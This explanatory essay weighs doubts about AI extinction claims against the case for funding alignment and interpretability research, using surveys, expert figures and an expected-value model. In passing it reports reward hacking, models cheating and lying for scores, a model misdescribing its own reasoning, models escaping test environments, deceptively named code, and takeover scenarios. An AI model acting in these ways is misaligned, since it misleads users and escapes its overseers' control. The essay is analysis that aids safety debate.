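# Doubting AI Extinction Claims While Supporting Alignment and Interpretability Research

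## The research, the extinction claim and the four positions people hold

AI alignment research is work on getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability research studies a trained model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Both are part of AI safety research, the wider field of reducing harm from AI systems. Some researchers in these two areas believe that AI may kill everyone, and in autumn 2026 they said so to a very large audience. Many others find that claim overblown but still want more of the research. This combination of views sounds awkward, partly because people describe it in imprecise terms.

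### The terms

In reward hacking, a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing what the measure was supposed to capture. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners and rewarded it for points, assuming that scoring well would mean finishing the race. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet the program scored about 20% higher than human players.

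This is harmless in a game but matters more in a program that writes software or handles passwords, and the fault has not gone away. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argued that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He said that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. Christiano co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that helped make ChatGPT possible.

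Interpretability research addresses a different problem. The makers of a language model cannot look up why it gave a particular answer, because it runs on billions of numbers that were set by training and not written by a person. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish older methods, which might show which parts of the input most affected the output, from mechanistic interpretability, which aims at a causal account of the procedure the model runs. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit, and combined them to get 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Nobody could have told from the text alone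 that this explanation was wrong.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control or most of their prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though people differ widely over which catastrophe they mean and by when. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% over a few decades and admits that the figure is a gut feeling. The same article cites a survey in which 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Common Dreams' *Postpone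 the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites as a reason to delay his company's share sale. Christiano's figure is roughly 50%, but it is for an AI takeover, and only if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. These figures shouldn't be ranked against each other because they cover different outcomes. Someone could accept Amodei's 25% and still think extinction very unlikely.

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

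Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote their paper because "AI safety" has come to mean two things. On the first meaning, which they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building or using AI, whatever the size of the harm. Work on a hiring program that marks down one group of applicants qualifies, as does work on privacy leaks or on a future machine that resists control. The definition excludes questions such as who may legitimately hold power over AI and what justice requires for people it has already injured. The two philosophers leave these questions to other fields because they are not mainly about preventing harm.

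Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the second meaning the Catastrophic Conception, which holds that AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They found it throughout the field's own writing. A 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues describes the AI safety problem as a threat that humanity will die out or be permanently disempowered. The Wikipedia article on the subject opens with the broad definition and then adds a particular concern with existential risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, went further in a 2025 Bloomberg Law profile, where he took safety to mean a less than 50% chance that a billion people will die. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would agree to the broad meaning if asked, then go back to working with the narrow one. Research on bias or misinformation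 therefore ends up at the margin of the field, even though the field's stated definition covers it.

Someone who thinks extinction talk is overblown but wants more money for AI safety research may seem inconsistent to a listener who takes "safety" in the narrow sense of preventing extinction, because they appear to want protection from a threat they doubt. The broad sense includes other harms, so a listener who uses it will see no conflict in doubting one harm and wanting protection from the others.

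Even the narrow meaning leaves the doubter more room than it seems to, because "catastrophic" can describe harms far short of extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples of catastrophic harm include large-scale terrorism and warfare between states. An attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be a catastrophe, but it would leave about eight billion alive. A person who thinks extinction far-fetched can still greatly fear such an attack. It belongs to what may be called ordinary harms, meaning all AI harms short of extinction or permanent loss of human control, including very large ones. "Ordinary" is a strange word for mass murder, but the term is defined this way because the dispute is about extinction.

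Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad meaning. They argue that it explains what the field's typical projects have in common, and that it would lead people to judge each effort on its merits instead of by which camp it comes from. They also want researchers on social harms included when politicians discuss safety. A doubter will probably like all this, but should not rely on it too much. A broader definition removes the appearance of contradiction from the doubter's position, but it doesn't show that the money would be well spent. For example, research on how people could supervise a machine much cleverer than they are may or may not reduce a harm the doubter believes in, depending on the work.

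### Autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI and, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people and helps to build its own successors, and were "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The timing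 probably helped, because both companies had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the resignation by writing that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some later accounts round his figure to about 10%, but he said more than 10%. This was his own estimate, not the company's, and he also said that the risk from models available today remains low, as Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported.

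More senior people supported the warning. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", an exchange that Prospect magazine later cited as an example of credulous interviewing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly and soon. Despite the article's title, his quoted words concern loss of control, which people might survive. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

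The backlash came within days. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to the number itself, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, no field has a record of predicting one, and a percentage from a man with Hubinger's job title sounds to most people like an expert estimate. The objection seems fair, and Hinton's candour about his own figure supports it. But a lack of expertise would undermine an estimate of one in a million as much as an estimate of 10%.

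Other critics worried more that the number draws attention away from other problems. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that blind belief in extinction claims means missing real risks, such as economic destabilisation. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, similarly criticised regulation aimed at a future fantasy while power accumulates in the present, writing in Prospect. Ian Bremmer, writing for GZERO Media, criticised the extinction claim as vague. When pressed on how AI would end humanity, Coxon suggested a synthetic virus or a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, which Bremmer considers crises that could kill people without ending civilisation.

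Bremmer also suspected a commercial motive, since companies that are about to sell shares gain from looking all-powerful. That explanation fits Coxon rather badly, because he left Anthropic before any of his equity vested. He did keep a stake in OpenAI, and he promised its value to AI safety organisations only in November, a few days after people on social media ridiculed him for saying that he liked the money. Even when a speaker's motive is a reason to trust him less, his claim may still be true.

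None of these critics thinks AI is harmless. But Bremmer and Stilgoe want regulation and government oversight, and a reader can agree with them over Hubinger without having a view on whether alignment research deserves funding. The same is true of *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay by two longtime critics of environmental doom-mongering. They see little sign that AI agents act of their own volition, but add that a government or a criminal could still use software without a will to do terrible damage.

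### The four positions

A person can believe or doubt the extinction claim, and can support the research or not, so there are four possible positions. Hubinger believes the claim and works on alignment for a living. MIRI believes it more strongly and gives priority to halting development. MIRI's Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50% and wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI. Bloomberg's editors doubt the claim and back the research, in an October 2026 editorial that The Korea Times also ran as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. Stilgoe comes closest to doubting the claim without supporting the research. He treats the claim as a fantasy and wants the effort to go into governing technology that already exists, though his complaint in Prospect is about regulation, not research. These examples show that people do separate the two attitudes, but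 not whether they are right to.

People who believe the extinction claim disagree about how much research can do about the danger, and they don't all fit neatly into one position. MIRI did much to found the field, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote its earlier advice to "prioritize early research into aligning future AI systems". It still has the same fears but now puts a different remedy first. Coxon has made a similar shift in a few months. In November he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters as the company made its stock market debut, and told the news agency AFP that he would ideally do safety research but that there was not enough time for it. *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), the interview as published by The Standard, quotes him as saying that AI was "a political problem now, not a technical problem". Ten days earlier, at Stanford, he had been unsure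 whether he would have done more good by staying and doing that research. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's alignment methods fail, and he also thinks the industry should probably slow down now.

Bloomberg's editors give two main reasons for their doubt. Studies such as the International AI Safety Report, they write, show that the grim scenarios are far from an expert consensus, and follow-up analyses have traced the recent incidents with rogue agents to poor oversight and engineering more than to mysterious new capabilities. The lack of consensus is weaker support than they suggest, because experts may not agree that extinction is unlikely either. The editors then ask Congress for confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clearer liability, money for government testing and hardened infrastructure. They also briefly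 ask for more investment in interpretability and alignment research.

They give no separate reason for that last item, though they do say that even unlikely risks deserve to be taken seriously. If that is why they want the research, their support depends on the danger they have just played down, so it should weaken as their doubt grows. Their support need not weaken if they want the research because of hacking and faulty software.

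## State which extinction claim you doubt

A person who calls extinction talk overblown may mean that extinction is less likely than the warnings suggest, that it is further off, or that it would happen in a different way. They may also mean that the people warning about it are insincere or have something to gain, or that the warnings get more attention than the evidence warrants. Someone can hold any one of these doubts without the others, and each has different consequences for research.

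### The probability is lower

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued for years that the danger is exaggerated. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted a passage in which he accused those who fear AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious assumption after another. He has a point about the arithmetic. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has about a 3% chance of happening.

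In September 2026 Pinker gave further reasons in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. He argued that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity running from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any real intelligence is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, even a brilliant machine would have to run trials before it could build a new weapon, and trials take time and often fail.

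In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that the same process will produce better successors. He cited a study in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' scores on any given test. He also cited a 2017 joke paper, which argues that no machine can be bigger than a human because "bigger" might mean taller or fatter, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a human. Pinker's case is also weaker because he wrongly guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple sums.

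Alexander has the stronger argument that models are becoming more capable in general. But an extinction estimate also requires assumptions about what such a model would try to do and whether people could stop it, and test scores are poor evidence about either.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on research than on the probability of extinction. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on Pinker's letter, says that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. It also says that Alexander puts the probability of extinction at 20% and wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker's lower estimate gives him one less reason to support safety work, but the other risks he takes seriously are still reasons to support it.

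Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, also finds the lesser harms worrying, but he considers them entirely avoidable. Many impressive AI systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with large language models, so slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI in general.

Rejecting the numbers altogether, as Gold did, is a different objection that undermines low estimates as much as high ones. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where the insiders' percentages come from and likens them to the fantastical projections that start-ups show investors. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gave such uncertainty as a reason for joining the scientific advisory panel of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute.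 He wrote that he didn't know how worried to be, and that with the stakes so high he wanted as many people as possible to think about it seriously. His reason depends on being uncertain, so it doesn't apply to someone who is confident that the probability is tiny.

### What the surveys measure

Published estimates differ partly because surveys ask different people different questions. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and asked how far they agreed with various statements. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that used an open question, and the team sorted the answers by hand. Two other exercises asked for probabilities. The organisers of an existential risk summit polled attendees in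 February 2026. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from subject specialists and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5% to 95% |
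| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists | Probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for specialists |
| Field | 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed | Agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated" | 43% agree |
| Karanam | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |

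The safety leaders' 25% covers more than extinction, because their question included futures in which people survive but hold no power. One of them put extinction below 10%. Some thought losing control would not necessarily be a catastrophe if human values persisted. The organisers acknowledged that these leaders had made careers out of worrying about these risks, and one critic complained that the invitations had favoured people who already agreed with each other.

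The superforecasters had no such careers to protect, but they answered before ChatGPT's release. The answers behind their median also varied enormously. Among superforecasters and specialists together, excluding a few who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave 5% or 10% depending on the phrasing, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

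Field's survey gives no probabilities, but it comes closest to measuring how common it is to doubt extinction claims while supporting safety research. In the survey, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Being concerned is a weaker commitment than wanting to fund research, but only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

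Field suspects that much of the doubt comes from unfamiliarity. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also come through the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

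### The date is later

Coxon's warning included a date. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do about it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, objected mainly to the timing. He said Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon, but found the account of how the two companies think disconcerting and plausible.

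Talking Points Memo reports that Marcus also argues that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin. The argument has some merit, because a person who trains language models may be good at predicting how soon a model will write better software but have no idea how long it takes to make and spread a pathogen.

Believers reply that people who said "not soon" have a poor record. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 post on the book of the same name by Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. He told a commenter who wanted less futuristic talk that in 2015 reasonable people had dismissed as science fiction the idea that AI would soon write term papers and solve Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is good evidence against confidence that some mental skill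 is decades away, but weaker evidence about laboratories, factories and power stations, where progress depends on physical processes that take time.

A later date gives research longer to succeed, but it also weakens the case for doing the research now. Another commenter on the same post said that a ten-year head start had produced nothing significant on alignment, because most useful work requires an actual AI to study. Aaronson largely agreed about the past. That argument for waiting is much weaker now that capable systems exist, though someone might still save some money for work on the systems of the 2030s. The summit attendees who expected AI capable of nearly all human jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the danger of misaligned systems taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

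### The route is different

Some doubters accept that AI could contribute to a disaster but don't expect a misaligned system to seize control. One of Field's respondents worried more about slow damage to society, such as fake news eroding a shared view of the world and autonomous weapons making military confrontation more frequent. Others expect people to do the harm. Aaronson gave a detailed version of this view in *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, during a year at OpenAI working on AI safety theory.

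He borrowed his labels from Judaism. "Orthodox" worriers were those around Yudkowsky and MIRI. "Reform" worriers included himself and, as far as he could tell, a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences, four of them about the danger itself:

- The Orthodox fear an AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them. The Reform side worries at least as much about bad people using AI as a weapon.
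- The Orthodox expect an AI to go from harmless-looking to murderous in hours or days. The Reform side expects a slow disaster that informed people see coming for decades and fail to prevent.
- The Orthodox think that a superintelligence could talk its way to whatever physical resources it needs. The Reform side thinks that it would need a stable power source, robust links to the physical world and probably human allies.
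- The Orthodox believe that a few engineers will decide humanity's fate. The Reform side thinks that almost everything matters, including whether an invasion of Taiwan changes who gets the best chips.

The other four were about what to do. The Orthodox saw little use in public outreach and thought mainstream science was too slow, whereas Aaronson wanted to win over both the public and scientists. They discussed a "pivotal act", such as using an obedient AI to impose worldwide surveillance so that nobody could build a dangerous one, but he feared that such an act would itself cause the catastrophe. They also had limited interest in research on existing systems, but he considered it one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas work.

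Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, answered point by point in the comments. He accepted half of the list as roughly fair: the passages on engineers, outreach, deceptive AI and existing systems. He rejected the rest as mischaracterisation. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of six months, not just hours or days. He said the Orthodox also feared that a pivotal act could go wrong, and would love to have mainstream science on board. According to him, they knew that an AI needs electricity, but expected a clever one to get it fairly easily by pretending to be nice and then persuading or hacking.

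Kokotajlo and Aaronson disagree most usefully about how much time will pass between AI that people could use to destroy the world and AI that could destroy it by itself. Kokotajlo guessed perhaps a year, with about a 5% chance that people would actually destroy the world in that year. Aaronson guessed decades. Misuse is the smaller part of the danger if Kokotajlo is right. But if Aaronson is right, research should deal with misuse first, because a world that fails to do so may never face the danger of AI acting by itself.

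Kokotajlo also asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, could show which methods would work on a system that deceives its makers. Aaronson replied that researchers could already train a language model to lie and then look inside it for something like its true beliefs. In 2023 he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he expected the ability to deceive to grow gradually, like other abilities. Someone had asked a GPT model for a sorting program that secretly mistreated the number five, and it wrote code with a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's deceit. He conceded that the problem would look impossible if deception were already perfected when it first appeared.

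He still took the probability of extinction seriously. When asked for a figure, he gave at least a one in six chance of human extinction from all causes over the next century, and he thought AI would more likely than not play a role if that happened. That implies a more than 8% chance of an extinction involving AI. He had avoided alignment research for years because it had neither a mathematical theory nor data, but he changed his mind once researchers had real systems to test their ideas on.

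By 2025 Aaronson had moved closer to Yudkowsky's view. Models were lying to people in pursuit of goals and hacking the criteria used to evaluate them, as Yudkowsky had warned decades earlier. Aaronson was still not nearly as confident of doom as Yudkowsky, and he still expected practical bottlenecks before any AI could cover the earth in self-replicating machines. But he wanted governments to be more cautious, and he considered more alignment research a straightforward thing to ask for.

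A response to the original post, *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, objected that Aaronson's "Reform" and "Orthodox" labels treated AI safety as a religion and invited tribal warfare. The labels also group views that people can easily hold separately. One reader scored himself on the eight points and came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one.

Doubts about how AI would cause extinction affect which research to support more than how much. Teaching an AI to do what its user intends doesn't protect against a user who intends murder. Teaching it to refuse when its designers want it to offers some protection, but only while they control the model. Aaronson pointed out that anyone who has a released model can run it without the safeguards. Many believers have also shifted towards concern about misuse. Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from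 using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. Neither alignment nor interpretability research is an obvious remedy for the slow social damage that some doubters fear.

### The speakers are insincere or self-interested

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball presents the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed. Talk of future catastrophe can make a company look powerful before a share sale, as Bremmer suspected, and it can also draw attention away from present complaints about copyright or jobs.

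Yudkowsky was warning about AI well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and according to Aaronson, the attention he attracted played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. Pinker also finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release products come from the community that had warned against it. If this is right, some founders feared AI before they had anything to sell, which makes it less likely that they are simply lying. They could still be self-interested, since a person can sincerely believe that AI is deadly and also find it convenient to believe that his own company should be the one to build it.

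Employees have given better evidence of sincerity than their employers. Noahpinion lists several who resigned over safety before Coxon did, including Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Amodei's call in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown is harder to interpret. It would slow Anthropic down, but a company near the front of a race may welcome an agreement that slows everyone. Talking Points Memo said that left-leaning critics were reflexively dismissing the warnings as scare tactics, and that this reaction fit their existing assumptions too easily.

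Proof that someone warned of extinction in bad faith would only remove their testimony as evidence. If a reader put the chance of extinction at 2%, raised it to 5% after hearing Hubinger, and then decided he was untrustworthy, the reader should return to 2%, not to zero. Doubts about motives matter more for deciding who should do the research. If a company gains from a finding that its model is safe, or that it is frighteningly powerful, there is good reason to pay outsiders to check.

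### The warnings get too much attention

Karanam uses the London survey to counter media hype. Existential risk was not among the top ten concerns, while 10.6% of answers mentioned malicious use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. These figures give some support to Albergotti's and Stilgoe's complaint that extinction talk crowds out more immediate problems.

The question asked what worried people most, though, and a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still answer "misinformation". Attention should depend on how bad an outcome would be, not only how likely it is. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives* that AI doing away with humanity was "very unlikely". Yet he had signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside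 pandemics and nuclear war.

A person can consistently think extinction gets too many headlines and want more research, because publicity and grants are separate, even if one affects the other. Support might come from people concerned about the "black box" problem, which interpretability research addresses. Slightly more researchers in the London survey named that problem than existential risk (3.8% against 3.4%).

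### Turning "AI doom is hype" into a claim

To turn the slogan into a claim a believer could dispute, the doubter has to specify an outcome, a date, a route and a probability. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book found that their case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* suggests a fourth question, which is whether extinction would follow if a superintelligence were able and inclined to dominate the world. Safety advocates who accept that premise still disagree about the answer.

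The table below turns these questions into steps, with invented numbers for a doubter and a believer. Each percentage assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Doubter | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to overpower humanity exists by the end of 2036 | 40% | 80% |
| It has goals its makers did not intend, and nobody corrects them in time | 20% | 50% |
| It tries to take over and succeeds by the end of 2036 | 20% | 60% |
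| Everyone dies as a result by the end of 2036 | 25% | 50% |
| **All four** | **0.4%** | **12%** |

The doubter can now replace "AI doom is hype" with "The chance that a misaligned AI takes control and kills all humans by the end of 2036 is about 0.4%." The two people's estimates differ by a factor of two to three at each step and by a factor of 30 at the end. Multiplying steps like this tends to give low totals and leaves out any route not in the table, so the doubter should treat 0.4% as an estimate for one narrow claim. It is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, unless most of his estimate comes from other routes, but it is compatible with the safety leaders' 25%, which runs to 2100 and includes outcomes that people survive.

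Each part of the restated claim affects a different decision about research. The probability determines how much the research is worth as protection against extinction, and this doubter should value that protection at about a thirtieth of what the believer does. The outcome determines what else the research might prevent. The doubter gives a takeover a 1.6% chance, so a takeover that leaves survivors is three times as likely as one that kills everyone. The route affects which projects to choose, and the doubter still needs a separate estimate for people using AI as a weapon. The date affects when to spend, because a risk of 0.4% by 2036 could still be much larger by 2060.

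If the doubter then learned that every executive who warned of extinction had done so to raise a share price, the only numbers in the table that would change are those based on an executive's word.

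## Work out what the doubt does to the value of the research

Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction should value alignment and interpretability research less than a believer does. Whether they should still support funding it depends on what else the research achieves, what it costs and what would happen without it.

### The formula

For each harm that the research might reduce, a funder needs four numbers:

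- *p*, the probability that the harm happens in a given year
- *L*, the loss if it does happen, in dollars
- *r*, the fraction of the expected loss that the research removes
- *a*, the added effect, written here as the share of that reduction that would not have come about without the extra money

Multiplying the four gives the yearly benefit for one harm. The funder adds up the benefits for all the harms, then subtracts the cost of the research (*C*) and the damage from any side effects (*S*), such as helping companies build more powerful systems sooner:

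Yearly value = sum of (*p* × *L* × *r* × *a*) − *C* − *S*

Extinction is one term in this sum. Setting its probability to zero removes that term and leaves the others unchanged, so the total gets smaller but need not become negative.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A research programme costs $1 billion a year and has no harmful side effects. Ordinary harms from AI cost the world an expected $100 billion a year, and the programme cuts them by 2%, which is worth $2 billion. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. The funder values each life at $2 million, so the loss would be $16 quadrillion. The programme also cuts the risk of extinction by a thousandth of its previous level. For now, assume none of these benefits would have come about without the money.

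If the chance of extinction is 10% over a decade, taken as 1% a year, the expected loss is $160 trillion a year, and a thousandth of that is $160 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Hubinger thinks the chance is higher than 10%. If it is 0.1% over a decade, the same calculation gives $1.6 billion. If it is zero, reducing extinction risk adds nothing to the research's value, but the research still brings in $2 billion for a cost of $1 billion.

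The $16 quadrillion figure is well over a hundred times what the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. It makes more sense as a total of what people would pay to reduce small risks. If people will each pay $2 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a million of them will together pay $2 million to avoid one death on average. In the example, when extinction has a 10% chance per decade, the research lowers everybody's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000, which is worth $20 per person, or $160 billion for the whole world.

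The figure of $100 billion for ordinary harms is also invented, but some evidence suggests that it is not absurd. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel thought that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If each of the 18 risks had that chance of causing a $100 billion loss, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year from each, or $36 billion a year in total. A million deaths, valued at $2 million each, would be a $2 trillion loss, so a single risk with a 2% annual chance of causing them would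 have an expected loss of $40 billion a year.

These sums are rough, because the categories overlap and the panelists all work on AI and its governance. They also include harms that alignment research would barely reduce, such as inequality and environmental damage, which were among the five risks that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions. A doubter should count only the harms that the research could reduce, and for some projects those may total far less than $100 billion.

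### What companies would have done anyway

A company that sells an AI assistant will lose customers if the assistant deletes their files or lies about having finished a job. The company therefore has its own reasons to pay for research into making models do what users want, and an outside funder may pay for results that would have come anyway.

If companies would have achieved three quarters of the ordinary benefit without help, the programme adds only a quarter of the original $2 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the programme costs, so whether it is worth funding now depends on the extinction term. The table shows the programme's value after costs under both assumptions, including for the doubter from the previous example, who put the chance of extinction by the end of 2036 at 0.4%.

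| Chance of extinction in a decade | Extinction term | Net value if companies would have done nothing | Net value if companies would have achieved three quarters of the ordinary benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160bn | $161bn | $159.5bn |
| 0.4% | $6.4bn | $7.4bn | $5.9bn |
| 0.1% | $1.6bn | $2.6bn | $1.1bn |
| 0% | $0 | $1bn | −$0.5bn |

In the last column, the programme breaks even when the chance of extinction is about 0.03% a decade, or one in 3,200. Someone who thinks the chance is lower than that should not fund it.

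The last column assumes that companies would have done nothing about extinction on their own. If they would have achieved three quarters of that benefit too, the research produces a loss of $0.1 billion at a 0.1% chance of extinction, but still a gain of $39.5 billion at 10%. So the argument from added effect is a serious problem for doubters but hardly affects believers.

The added effect of outside funding also varies between harms. A company has a stronger motive to protect its customers than to protect outsiders. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help rob a bank, the bank is usually not the customer paying for the chatbot. Outside money is therefore likely to achieve more when spent on preventing misuse than on making assistants reliable. The effect also depends on timing. If a company would have made the same discovery two years later, the funder has bought two years of its benefits.

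The same question applies to individual researchers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. His belief is a good reason to think the work is useful, but to know how much he adds, he would also have to ask who would do the job if he left, and how well.

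### Whether to fund it and how much to spend

A funder can decide whether the research is worth paying for without settling the chance of extinction, but only if two conditions hold. First, the benefits of reducing ordinary harms, counting only those the funding adds, must exceed the cost and the side effects. Second, the research must not make extinction more likely. The research is then worth funding even before counting any reduction in extinction risk, so a doubter and a believer should both support it.

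They will still disagree about the budget. Suppose the first billion dollars achieves what the example assumes, companies do nothing by themselves, and each further billion achieves half as much as the one before. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero gets $2 billion of benefit from the first billion, $1 billion from the second and $0.5 billion from the third, so they should stop at $2 billion. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a decade should also stop there, because the third billion would bring them $0.9 billion. Someone who puts it at 10% should spend $8 billion. The hundredfold disagreement about the risk between the last two produces a fourfold disagreement about the budget, though the gap in dollars would be wider if the returns fell more slowly.

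The chance of extinction also affects how the research ranks against other causes. Suppose a vaccination programme returned $5 for every dollar. It would be a better buy than the research for the person at zero, who gets $2 for each of the first billion dollars spent on research, and for the person at 0.1%, who gets $3.60. For the person at 10%, the research would be the better buy, at $162. So a doubter who shows that the research pays for itself has not shown that it deserves the next billion dollars, which is what people usually mean when they say "We should fund more alignment research."

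### Small probabilities of very large losses

Believers are right that the stakes make extinction hard to ignore, even for someone who thinks the risk is overblown. In the example, the research reduces ordinary harms by 2% and extinction risk by only 0.1%, yet reducing extinction risk accounts for more than half of the research's value once the chance of extinction passes about one in 800 (0.125%) per decade. The doubter puts that chance at 0.4%, so on these numbers about three quarters of the value would come from reducing extinction risk.

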